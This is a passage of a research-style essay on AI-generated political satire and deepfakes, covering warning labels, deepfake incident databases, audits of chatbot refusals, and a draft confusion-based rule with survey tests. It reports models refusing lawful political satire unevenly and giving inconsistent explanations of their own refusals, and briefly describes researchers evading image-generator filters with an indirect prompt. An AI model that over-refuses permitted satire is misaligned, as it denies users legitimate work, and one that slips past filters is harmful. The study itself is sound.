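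None of these experiments put an AI label and a satire label on the same satirical clip. The results on written satire suggest that the satire label would prevent more false belief than the AI label, because it covers the claim as well as the recording. An AI company could test this cheaply by showing the rain clip with each label alone, with both and with neither.

### What labels cost

Labels can make people doubt genuine footage. In the Carter experiment, a false warning on the real video reduced the share of people who relied on it by about 24 points. Even the general warning made people who watched the real confession less certain of his guilt, although it did not convince them that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend against general warnings. Politicians can exploit such doubts by dismissing real recordings as fake, a benefit that Brookings' *Watch out for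 false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* calls the "liar's dividend".

An older experiment found a similar tendency in memory. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people, many of them students, about 50 short clips of Joe Biden. A label under each clip read either "actual video" or "Deepfake". Participants later remembered the label correctly for 93.8% of the fake clips and 84.2% of the real ones, so they misremembered real clips as fake more often than fake clips as real.

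The memory results are encouraging for labels, but every clip had one, so the experiment cannot show how much the labels helped. Some people may also have worked out the answer later from how odd the statement was. The researchers made the fakes by animating photographs and using a voice-changing app.

If only some fakes carry labels, people may trust the unlabelled ones more, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI labels made people more willing to believe false claims paired with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims paired with AI-generated pictures.

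This is a serious problem for a company that labels its own model's output, because other companies' models and downloadable ones will produce unlabelled fakes. According to Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation*, adding "verified" labels to reliable sources removed the effect in one study, but checking that many sources is expensive. Automatic detectors cannot yet reliably catch the unlabelled fakes either. Shykula and colleagues tried nine detectors on their new clips, and the best scored 69.7, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. It had scored 89.9 on an older collection.

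There is much less evidence on whether labels spoil jokes. The people in the Ohio State test valued the satire warning, but they could still have laughed less because of it. The Onion and the judge in the California case both thought a prominent disclaimer ruins the comedy, and they may be right about deadpan work in particular. A researcher could test this by asking people to rate the same joke with and without a label, or with the label at the end.

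The label experiments also showed people a post with its label in place, so they did not measure the effect of losing the label in a repost.

### What the results suggest about each factor

Realism strongly affects whether people think a recording is authentic, as results from newer generators show. It has less effect on whether they believe the event happened, at least when the claim is plausible, since a headline alone about Warren was as convincing as a video. A rule for satire should therefore not treat low realism as proof that a work is safe.

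Absurdity seems to make fakes much easier to recognise. In a further experiment, Barari and colleagues asked the same participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. About 89% correctly identified a fake in which Trump announced his resignation, but only 21% identified one in which Hillary Clinton made an ordinary remark about her opponent's tax plan. The clips also differed in other ways, including setting and quality, and participants could have rejected the resignation because they would have heard about a real one. The rain ban should be even easier to reject, because it is impossible as well as unreported. Viewers would not have these clues if a satirist wrote a line that the senator might really say.

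A label can work only if people see it. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) found in two online experiments that readers paid little attention to labels on news stories, though they remembered a label better when it explained the type of story. Some people in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues admitted that they had missed the label at first, even though they were shown only one post. A company should give a label little weight until it has checked that people notice it at normal scrolling speed.

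There is less evidence on the effect of the source. The deepfake-warning experiment with about 1,000 people also varied the credibility of a witness in the video. People thought the information from a credible witness was more reliable, but they were no less likely to think the video was fake. In an online experiment with 366 people, researchers attributed the same satirical content to a well-known satirical outlet or to a traditional newspaper. The results suggested that publishing satire could damage readers' trust in the newspaper. Neither experiment shows how many people would believe the rain ban if it appeared under a comedy site's name.

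The **viewer's politics** can affect belief in a fake and memory of its label differently. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the Warren scandals. Tenhundfeld and colleagues found that Republicans also considered the fake Biden statements more believable, but people who disliked Biden were better at remembering which clips had carried a deepfake label. Other traits also matter. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites studies in which people who tended to think analytically were less likely to find deepfakes credible.

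Viewers' party affected their judgments most when the footage was genuine. When Barari and colleagues showed people a real recording of Obama hinting at a deal with the Russian president, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats thought it was authentic. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. A test of the rain clip should therefore include real, unflattering footage of the senator. If the senator's supporters judge both to be fake, they may not have recognised the satire.

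## What AI systems produce and what happens to it

A company can write a sensible rule for satire and still release a model that doesn't follow it. Auditors check for this by sending the same requests to many models and counting the refusals. Other researchers collect political deepfakes that people have posted, which gives some idea of what happens to a joke after its maker shares it.

### Refusals to mock political leaders

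The audit most relevant to satire is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, which also reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked each one for a limerick satirising a leader or institution and, separately, for a protest flyer criticising the same target. (Meta funds the Board through a trust and made one of the ten models, but the Board reports that Meta had no role in the research.)

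The Board chose four targets in each of ten places, including a named leader and the government as a whole. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish people for criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) either have no laws against such criticism or hardly ever enforce them. The Board sent every request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address. A poem without criticism counted as a refusal.

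The models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal (refusals for each request fulfilled) were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1) because it is based on only ten places.

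| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |

Some of these figures are doubtful because the Board's separate breakdown for Taiwan conflicts with them for the Gemini and DeepSeek models and GPT-5.2. For example, the breakdown shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of the requests about Taiwan, but the Board also reports that this model refused none. The overall contrast between the two groups of countries is probably more reliable than the ranking of those models.

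The refusals had little to do with confusion. Hardly anyone would mistake a limerick for a news report, whoever it mocks, so a rule based on confusion would allow nearly all limericks. The percentages combine limericks with flyers, which most of the models refused more often, so the refusal rate for satire alone was probably lower. But the difference between countries is hard to defend even for flyers, since a flyer criticising Xi Jinping is no more likely to mislead people than one criticising Donald Trump.

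The models' explanations were inconsistent too. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers about Trump and all five about King Charles, but refused all five about Xi. Its explanation in one refusal was that it could not criticise Xi "or any other political leader". Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia. The Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, so these answers don't prove that either company trained its model to follow such a rule. A satirist still can't tell from them what would make the request acceptable.

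Speech laws are probably not the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, where people can criticise the government freely, but only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The Board could not tell whether such differences came from the training data, from later adjustments or from deliberate restrictions.

The models refused more than 90% of requests for material involving violence, regardless of the target's country. Half of these requests asked for a satirical limerick "depicting or endorsing violence" against the target. That wording covers both slapstick and incitement, so the result does not show whether a model would write slapstick, such as a senator being hit with a pie.

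### Party differences and changes over time

The Board did not compare politicians from rival parties in the same country, so its audit cannot show whether models refuse jokes about one party more often. A Washington Post test, which Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes, put political questions to several models. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments and Gemini gave arguments from both sides, according to Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*

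That is weak evidence about satire. A model could lean left when it discusses taxes and still write equally rude limericks about both parties. A better test would be to request the same joke about pairs of equally well-known politicians, one from each party, and compare the results, because a model that fulfils every request might still mock one side more harshly.

Audits also go out of date quickly. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, found in February 2024 that most chatbots refused more than 40% of its prompts. In a similar exercise, The Future of Free Speech (2025) sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight newer models and found that refusals had become less common. Seven of the eight refused requests for social media posts more often than requests for abstract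 arguments on the same subject. This could be a problem for satirists, who usually want something they can post.

Developers also run their own tests. Meta reported that its models' refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. But in the Board's audit, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of the requests about restrictive countries. The two tests used different prompts, so both may be right. Still, a low average can hide a high refusal rate for a particular group of targets.

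The Board also tested the models directly, with the cloud providers' optional safety filters switched off, so a person using a chatbot app might get more or different refusals.

All these audits tested text. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) cites researchers who easily got around the restrictions of mainstream image generators. One prompt for Midjourney read "evil politicians grinning, sad children, Comet pizza shop", an allusion to a well-known conspiracy theory. A filter that looks for politicians' names would miss this prompt because it contains none, but might block a request for a harmless cartoon that names a senator.

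### How much of the collected material is satire

Walker and colleagues at Purdue University built the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. They began collecting cases in June 2023 and included some going back to 2017. They start from news reports about prominent fakes and follow the links to other articles and posts. At first they covered mainly the United States and left out audio-only recordings.

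Coders record whether the person sharing each item presented it as real or fake, and what the item seems intended to achieve, such as satire, entertainment or damage to someone's reputation. Coders can record several goals for one item, which suits political satire because jokes about politicians are often also meant to damage their reputations. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that coders have to infer these goals and that their judgements are partly subjective.

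Several members of the team later sorted 70 of the database's deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, used two criteria, whether the item looked realistic and whether it flattered its subject:

| Name | Description | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fanfake | Unrealistic and positive, such as a candidate as a superhero | 43.5% |
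| Foefake | Unrealistic and negative, such as an opponent as Darth Vader | 34.8% |
| Darkfake | Realistic and negative, such as an invented scandal | 11.6% |
| Glowfake | Realistic and positive, such as a fine speech never given | 10.1% |

(The percentages fit a total of 69 items, so the researchers may have left one unclassified.)

More than three-quarters of the items were therefore unrealistic, but not all of these were satire, since most praised their subject. Foefakes are the category closest to satire, because their makers often call them that.

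The photorealistic clip of a senator banning rain would count as a darkfake because it is realistic and unflattering. Wack and colleagues describe darkfakes as malicious, so their classification has no obvious place for realistic satire. An AI company that copied this classification would treat a deadpan comedian the same way as someone who fakes footage to deceive people.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a different collection in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight Institute. WIRED magazine had gathered its 78 cases of AI use from 2024 elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78, or in 39 of 74 if financial scams are left out.

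Kapoor and Narayanan's 39 cases include much besides satire, such as candidates who openly used AI to translate their speeches and chatbots that gave wrong answers about elections. Their case list, Princeton University's *WIRED data*, has no category for satire. The Democratic National Committee's AI parody of a song by Lara Trump appears under campaigning.

Content classed as "not deceptive" can still be harmful. The list puts a pornographic fake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in this group, which is reasonable if the only question is deception. The group also includes a video that falsely showed the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister. Kapoor and Narayanan judged what the makers apparently intended, but some viewers may still have believed the video.

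Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated what each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost to make without AI, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. If they are right, an AI company that refuses to make a fake will rarely stop a determined campaign. The price may matter more to amateurs. Kapoor and Narayanan priced a voice actor at $200 an hour, but the man who made the fake Biden robocall of January 2024 said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

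Other researchers reached different totals for 2024. The German Marshall Fund, a US policy organisation, listed 133 election deepfakes, though it started counting in September 2023. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count of 215 cases of deepfake disinformation across 50 countries.

All these totals count only fakes that somebody noticed and reported. Journalists are more likely to write about a fake that fooled people than about a joke everyone understood, so the totals probably undercount satire. They also miss any fake so convincing that nobody has exposed it. None of them shows how many viewers believed an item.

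The share of deceptive fakes might also grow if makers faced smaller legal and reputational risks. *Generative Propaganda*, the study of Taiwan and India, found that influencers and political consultants kept their use of AI obvious or flattering partly to avoid those risks.

### How fakes and jokes lose their context

Many viewers thought the Belgian party's 2018 video of Donald Trump was real, even though its speech included an admission that it was fake. Ullrich describes it as one of the first known deepfakes from a political party, so few viewers would have been looking out for one. Such an admission also works only if viewers understand that it refers to the video itself.

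Ullrich's article also describes an altered video of the gun-control campaigner Emma González. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, González tore up a shooting target in a video, and someone altered the footage to show González tearing up the US Constitution. The fake did less damage than it might have because the editing was poor, the press was paying close attention, and anyone could compare it with the original. A clip that AI has generated from a written description, like the one about the rain ban, has no original to compare it with.

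A satire label does not always stop someone from presenting an image as real. In 2024 Donald Trump shared a set of images suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. One showed a post labelled "satire", with AI-made pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. The set also included genuine photographs of a Trump supporter in a similar shirt. Trump presented the pictures as evidence of real support, even though the satire label was still visible.

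Kapoor and Narayanan coded Trump's post as deceptive, although the pictures began as a labelled joke. Elon Musk reposted the Kamala Harris parody without its label. In both cases, the person who changed the context had a far larger audience than the original creator.

Sudan's army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. In March 2024, members of the public made a fake recording in which the group's leader, known as Hemedti, seemed to plot with civilian politicians before the war. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) includes it among fakes that people made as sarcasm or to raise awareness. The recording was openly described as AI-generated, but other people and national television later shared it as authentic.

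Viewers have less reason to expect a joke in official campaign material. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, published a video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. The AI Incident Database lists it as an apparent deepfake of him endorsing a government shutdown.

A news report in the AI Incident Database contrasts it with earlier political fakes that were easy to spot, including one that viewers could recognize at once by its cartoonish sombrero and moustache. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, warned that leaders who post deceptive fakes also give the public good reason to doubt their real videos.

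The committee continued to use deepfakes in the 2026 midterm campaigns, according to *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The entry's AI-written summary describes the videos as eroding voters' trust. An incident report can document that a campaign published a realistic fake, but measuring a loss of trust would take a survey or an experiment.

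### How commenters in Sudan judged recordings

Mohamed also examined how people on X reacted to a fake recording and a real one. In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould posted what he called a recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, discussing an attack on civilians. Fact-checkers found that AI had generated it. Mohamed classified 106 of the most-liked comments and found that 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust.

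The distrust is less reassuring than it looks because only 10.3% of the reasons in the distrustful comments were suspicion of AI or fakery, while 37% were doubts about Gould or his motives. Another 16.4% came from people who seemed to accept the recording as real but rejected Gould's account of what it meant. These people were factually confused, though the study classified them as distrustful.

A real recording from 2023 caught the politician Mubarak Ardol in an embarrassing conversation. He said his opponents had made it with AI. Of 105 comments on his statement, 91.4% rejected this explanation and 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason for rejecting it was that AI could not produce a conversation with overlapping voices and private jokes. The commenters were right that the recording was real, but their reasoning becomes less reliable as voice cloning improves.

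People can also reject genuine footage. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread false claims that Hemedti was dead and that later videos of him were fake. The Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen one of those videos. Only 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

The comments cannot show what share of viewers were fooled. People who comment on political posts tend to be more partisan than those who scroll past, and the most-liked comments are not a random sample of all comments. Nobody asked the commenters whether they thought the recording was authentic, so Mohamed had to infer their beliefs from what they wrote.

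Even so, their reasons matter for anyone testing satire. Someone who dismisses the rain clip because they dislike the account that posted it might believe the same clip from an account they trust. A survey that records only whether people believed the clip would count that person as not at risk of confusion. That is a good reason to keep the trademark expert's follow-up question, which asks people why they answered as they did.

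## Writing and testing a confusion-based rule for an AI assistant

AI companies and platforms that restrict confusing content rarely specify whose understanding counts or how many people would have to be mistaken. A developer could fill those gaps by adapting trademark law's factors. The rule below is one example, and it deals mainly with factual confusion. No company, court or standards body has adopted it.

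### Translating the factors

| Trademark factor | Equivalent for satire | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Realism: how closely the work resembles a genuine recording or report | Carries over |
| Proximity | Closeness to what the person might really say or do | Changes |
| Strength | Fame | Changes, and can cut both ways |
| Marketing channels | Likely destination | Carries over as a prediction |
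| Buyer care | Viewer attention | Carries over |
| Context and disclaimers | How soon the joke appears, and whether a label survives a repost | Carries over |
| Actual confusion | Survey results for similar outputs | Carries over |
| Intent | A stated wish to deceive | Counts only against the user |
| Expansion into new products | (none) | Drops out |
| Quality | (none) | Drops out |
| (none) | Severity: what could happen if people believed it | New |
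| (none) | Timing: whether a correction could arrive soon enough | New |

Fame is the hardest factor to translate. A famous senator's announcement is news, so people have a reason to watch it and pass it on. Ullrich adds that well-known people are easier to fake because there is so much footage of them. But fame can also make a joke easier to recognise, as it did for the Bad Spaniels toy. If a famous senator really announced a ban on rain, viewers would expect other news outlets to report it. Fewer people would watch a clip of a county commissioner, but those who did would have little to check it against. A model should therefore use fame to adjust its assessment of the other factors rather than score it separately.

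A user's stated intent should count against a request when it shows a plan to deceive, as when the user asks for a clip that will fool voters. It should not count in the request's favor, because a promise that the clip is only a joke is very weak evidence.

Severity and timing matter because two equally confusing jokes can have very different consequences. Ullrich imagines a fake video, released in the October before an election, in which a presidential candidate insults voters in swing states. The same video released the following January would be just as believable but could no longer change the result.

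An unranked list of ten factors lets a model justify many different answers, so the rule needs to rank them. Thomas Reichert used an AI model to code about 11,000 federal trademark opinions from 1970 to 2025, according to Tushnet's *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception* (2026), a set of notes from a conference session. Judges discussed 6.35 factors on average, but similarity and proximity alone predicted 93.5% of outcomes. The other factors mostly worked as overrides. Careful buyers or an honest defendant could defeat a claim that looked strong on those two factors, and a famous trademark or bad faith could save one that looked weak. In *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont* (2026), Reichert proposes that the US trademark board focus on the same two factors and use the rest as tiebreakers.

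A rule for satire could similarly centre on plausibility and realism. An unmistakable joke would override those factors in the user's favour, and false information about voting would override them against the user. This structure is borrowed, though, and Reichert's figures measure judges' decisions, which may differ from what the public believes. At the same session, a participant named McKenna objected that similarity is "not found in nature", because judges use everything else they know about a case to decide how similar two marks are. The draft rule allows for this by using one overall estimate of belief instead of adding up separate scores.

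### Draft wording

> **Satire of real public figures.** Help users mock public figures, harshly if they wish, and treat all parties, governments and countries alike. Imagine an ordinary person who sees the work without its caption, the account name or this conversation. Estimate how likely that person is to believe that the event happened or that a recording is genuine. Start with how plausible the words or actions are for this figure and how closely the work resembles a real recording or report. Then adjust for how soon the joke becomes clear, how famous the figure is, where the work will probably appear and how closely people will look. Accept less risk of confusion if a mistaken belief could make someone lose their vote, safety or money, or if a correction would come too late. Choose the mildest response that keeps the risk acceptable: (1) fulfil the request as asked; (2) make the joke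 more evident, for example by moving the absurd part to the start; (3) add a satire label inside the work; (4) change the medium, for example from video to a cartoon; or (5) decline and explain why. Tell the user about any change. Decline if the user wants to deceive people. If you are unsure about a joke that would do little harm, fulfil the request. This rule does not permit anything that another rule forbids.

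Responses 2 and 3 are similar in severity. A deadpan writer may prefer a label to a rewritten joke, so the model should offer the choice when either would work.

OpenAI calls this kind of guidance a decision rubric, a list of considerations that helps a model choose consistently in grey areas. It also wants rules to be substantive enough that one reader can apply them to a realistic request and another can tell whether the answer is right. Phrases such as "ordinary person" and "enough" don't meet that standard without worked examples of borderline cases.

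The parts of the rule also need different levels of authority. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI lets users override a "guideline" by implication, as when a request to talk like a realistic pirate permits swearing. Making the joke more evident could be a guideline, so that a request for deadpan humour overrides it. A label on realistic video or a cloned voice should be at the "system" level, where users and developers cannot remove it but OpenAI can make exceptions, perhaps for a broadcaster that adds its own on-screen labels. Only the ban on deceiving voters belongs at the "root" level, which nobody can override. When two root rules conflict, the model does nothing by default, so each extra rule at that level makes an unnecessary refusal more likely.

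### Applying the rule to the rain ban

Here is how the draft applies to the mock announcement that a senator has banned rain:

| Factor | Written article | Cartoon | Realistic video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of the event | Very low | Very low | Very low for a ban, higher for a senator talking nonsense |
| Realism | Medium: written like a news report | Low | High |
| When the joke appears | In the headline | At first sight | When the senator says "rain" |
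| Fame | Helps: readers would expect wider coverage | Helps: readers recognise the caricature | Mixed: also makes the clip newsworthy |
| Likely destination | Satire site, then screenshots | Social media | Social media, among real news |
| Viewer attention | Often the headline only | A glance is enough | A few seconds, perhaps without sound |
| Severity | Low | Low | Low to medium |
| Timing | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline |
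| **Response** | Fulfil | Fulfil | Move the ban to the opening words and add a label |

The video gets a stricter response because its absurdity may not stop viewers from thinking it is real. They can believe that a senator announced a ban on rain without believing that rain can be banned. Politicians do sometimes say ridiculous things, and a viewer who takes the footage as genuine may conclude that the senator is ill or unfit for office. A headline reporting the same speech could also mislead people this way, but the article doesn't include footage that looks like proof.

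Small changes to the joke would change the result. If the senator bans garden hoses during a drought, the event becomes plausible and the article loses its main clue that it is satire. The model should then exaggerate the article or label it as satire, and offer the video as a cartoon. If the senator announces on the eve of an election that polling stations will close early because of rain, the model should decline to make a realistic video or a news-style article, since people might miss voting before anyone could correct the mistake. It could still draw a cartoon of the senator chasing clouds away from a polling station.

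### A test programme

A developer can't tell whether the rule works by reading it, so it needs to compare the model's predictions with what people actually believe.

**Sampling outputs.** The developer should collect several hundred satire requests, including real ones with personal details removed, and run them through the model. The sample should cover national and local politicians in text, pictures, audio and video. Testers should pick outputs for the survey at random within each format, because the funniest or most alarming examples would represent ordinary use poorly.

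Each output has a matched control. One group sees the finished output, and another sees a genuine, unrelated item about the same senator in the same format. Both groups then answer the same questions about the rain ban, and the difference between their answers is the net factual confusion.

The survey should use plain questions, starting with an open question about what the item shows, then asking whether the senator really said it and why the respondent thinks so. Trademark surveys use words such as "affiliation" that respondents may understand differently from lawyers. Tushnet, Sprigman and Tontrup are trying a short training module that explains the terms before the questions begin. They also let respondents answer that a product is merely "about" the trademark owner. A satire survey could similarly offer the answer "someone made this to mock the senator", but only after the open question,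 because the wording reveals that the item is satire.

**Retesting without context.** A third group sees the work as a repost might show it, with the caption and label removed and a video cut to a few seconds. Suppose 5% of people believe the complete rain clip, 14% believe the stripped version and 2% of the control group say the announcement happened:

Net confusion, complete = 5% − 2% = 3 points

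Net confusion, stripped = 14% − 2% = 12 points

The missing context would account for the other 9 points. A developer that tested only the complete clip would think it was safe.

The developer should report results separately for the senator's supporters, opponents and everyone else, and for people who rarely follow the news. This takes a large sample. Showing each of the three versions of one clip to a different set of 400 people in each of the three political groups would require 3,600 respondents.

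**Party-swapped pairs.** Suppose testers request the same joke about 200 pairs of politicians from rival parties, and the model declines exactly one request in 25 of those pairs. If it treated both parties alike, the 25 refusals should divide roughly evenly between the parties. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The developer would then need to survey people about those jokes, because a claim can be more believable about one politician than another, in which case the rule calls for different responses.

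The developer should use the results to revise the rule. If the model predicted little confusion for clips that many people believed, the developer can add those clips to it as worked examples.

### Why a rate is not a harm

The number of people a work misleads depends on its audience as well as its confusion rate:

People misled = viewers × net confusion rate

A clip that confuses 12% of its 10,000 viewers misleads 1,200 people, while one that confuses 2% of 5 million viewers misleads 100,000, more than 80 times as many. A rule with a 10% cut-off would catch only the first clip, even though it does less damage.

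The model has to respond before anyone knows how far a clip will spread, but it can allow for a small chance of a very large audience. Suppose a clip with a 2% confusion rate has a 99% chance of reaching 10,000 people and a 1% chance of reaching 5 million:

(0.99 × 10,000 × 0.02) + (0.01 × 5,000,000 × 0.02) = 198 + 1,000 = 1,198 people

Over 80% of the expected total comes from the unlikely case. This is a good reason to judge the stripped version, since a clip that reaches millions will probably have lost its caption by then. A platform can do better than the model here, because it can track a clip's audience and review the clip again at, say, 100,000 views.

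The number of people misled still doesn't measure harm, so the draft has no single numerical limit. If 100,000 people believe in the rain ban for an afternoon, they lose very little, but 1,200 people who go to vote on the wrong day lose their votes for good.

### Simulated survey respondents

Developers cannot survey the public before each response, so they will be tempted to have an AI model answer in the public's place. Researchers have tested this, often by giving a model a person's age, education and politics and asking it to answer as that person would.

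Some results are encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites early work in which simulated answers to US election surveys correlated with real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, found that models give unrealistic answers when asked directly for a numerical rating. They had the models answer in words instead, then converted the words to ratings. Across 57 surveys on personal care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method reached 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice, according to Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study*. (Some of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells such products.)

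*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) is more relevant to whether people would believe a fake senator than research on toothpaste purchases is. It tested how well models could imitate the participants in three surveys about false claims, two in the United States (486 and 377 people) and one in South Korea (708). The models' answers matched the broad pattern of belief and correlated modestly with those of the real participants. But they exaggerated the link between believing a claim and being willing to share it, and they depended too much on people's attitudes and habits and very little on whom people talk to. Participants in the climate survey had seen memes, but the models received only written descriptions of them. That part of the study therefore can't show how well a model predicts reactions to a picture, let alone a cloned voice.

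Exaggerated group differences could be a serious problem for political satire. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated answers from four models with two large surveys of real people, one American and one covering 63 countries. Its benchmark was a simple table of the most common answer among people with the same characteristics. No model predicted individual answers better than the strongest of the simple statistical methods it tested, and on the international survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The simulated answers also depended far more on identity than real people's answers did. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models were no better in this respect.

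A developer that tested the rain clip on simulated voters might therefore find that nearly all of the senator's opponents believed it and none of the supporters did. The developer might then restrict the clip because of a party divide that was largely an artifact of the model.

Other studies found different errors. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), researchers asked six models to reproduce the opinions of 391 people in the UK before and after they read Reddit comments. The models gave too many neutral answers and could not reproduce people's starting opinions. When given the real starting opinions, five of the six showed no consistent bias in one direction. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes earlier work that found consistent bias, too little variety and errors that change unpredictably with the topic.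 Because the errors vary by topic, a developer can't measure them once and subtract them from every later result.

### Asking a model what is reasonable

A developer could instead ask the model to make a single judgement of how a reasonable viewer would understand the work, much as a judge does in a defamation case. Arbel (2025) is optimistic about this approach in *The Generative Reasonable Person*. Arbel used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, and found that models reproduced some subtle patterns in people's answers. Arbel suggests that such models could become a kind of dictionary for judgements of reasonableness.

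Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about quantities, such as how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take. About half of the people gave a reasonable figure, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied much less. Nearly all the models answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home.

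That uniformity matters more for a confusion test than for a reasonable-reader test, because a confusion test measures the size of the mistaken minority. If a model gives the same answer every time, the measured confusion rate will be either zero or 100 percent. A developer that asked the model to judge the rain clip 1,000 times might get the same answer each time and wrongly treat those answers as survey results.

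The models' answers also favoured governments more than people's did. The models' median answer for how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation was 90 days, while the human median was 10. Across all the questions, the models' answers were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated, though these differences were modest. Patel and colleagues did not ask about satire. If the same tendencies affected judgements of jokes, a model would underestimate confusion among viewers unlike that group, and might be too protective of officials.

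A model may also overestimate confusion. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) warns that AI tools that can't consider context may predict confusion between brands where people would see none. An assistant with this fault would label or refuse jokes that everybody understands. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026), a report for the International Trademark Association, found no trademark office with a fully integrated AI system for this analysis and recommends using AI to assist human examiners.

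Simulated viewers are most defensible as a way to prepare a real survey. Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026), in *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, suggest using them to find leading questions and weak designs before paying for human respondents, but not as evidence. All three are consultants who help run litigation surveys, so they have a financial interest in the continued use of human surveys, but the research supports their advice. For the rain clip, a developer could try twenty versions of the questions on a model and then test the best two on people.

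An assistant answering a live request still has to predict whether people will be confused, but the developer can check those predictions against its surveys, separately for each format and type of joke. Newer models may predict better than the ones in these studies, and the same checks would show whether they do.

### Ambiguity in the wording

Even models that predict confusion well could apply the rule inconsistently, because different models interpret the same instruction differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the full text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* and had them judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48.1% of the responses noncompliant, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their overall agreement was only moderate, at 0.42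 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In one of the disputes about disclaimers, a user had asked how a bank assesses loans, and the response gave a simplified teaching example. One judge thought it was enough to explain that the example was only educational, while another required a warning that it was not professional financial advice. Models could disagree in the same way about whether a satirical website's name at the top of an article counts as a label. The draft therefore requires a label inside the work, though it should probably also specify the label's size and how long it stays on screen.

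Zhang and colleagues also found an easy way to detect problems with a rule. They gave difficult requests to five OpenAI models and measured how much the responses differed. All five broke the *Model Spec* in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. A developer could send a few hundred satire requests to several models and start by rewriting the parts of the rule that produce the widest range of responses.

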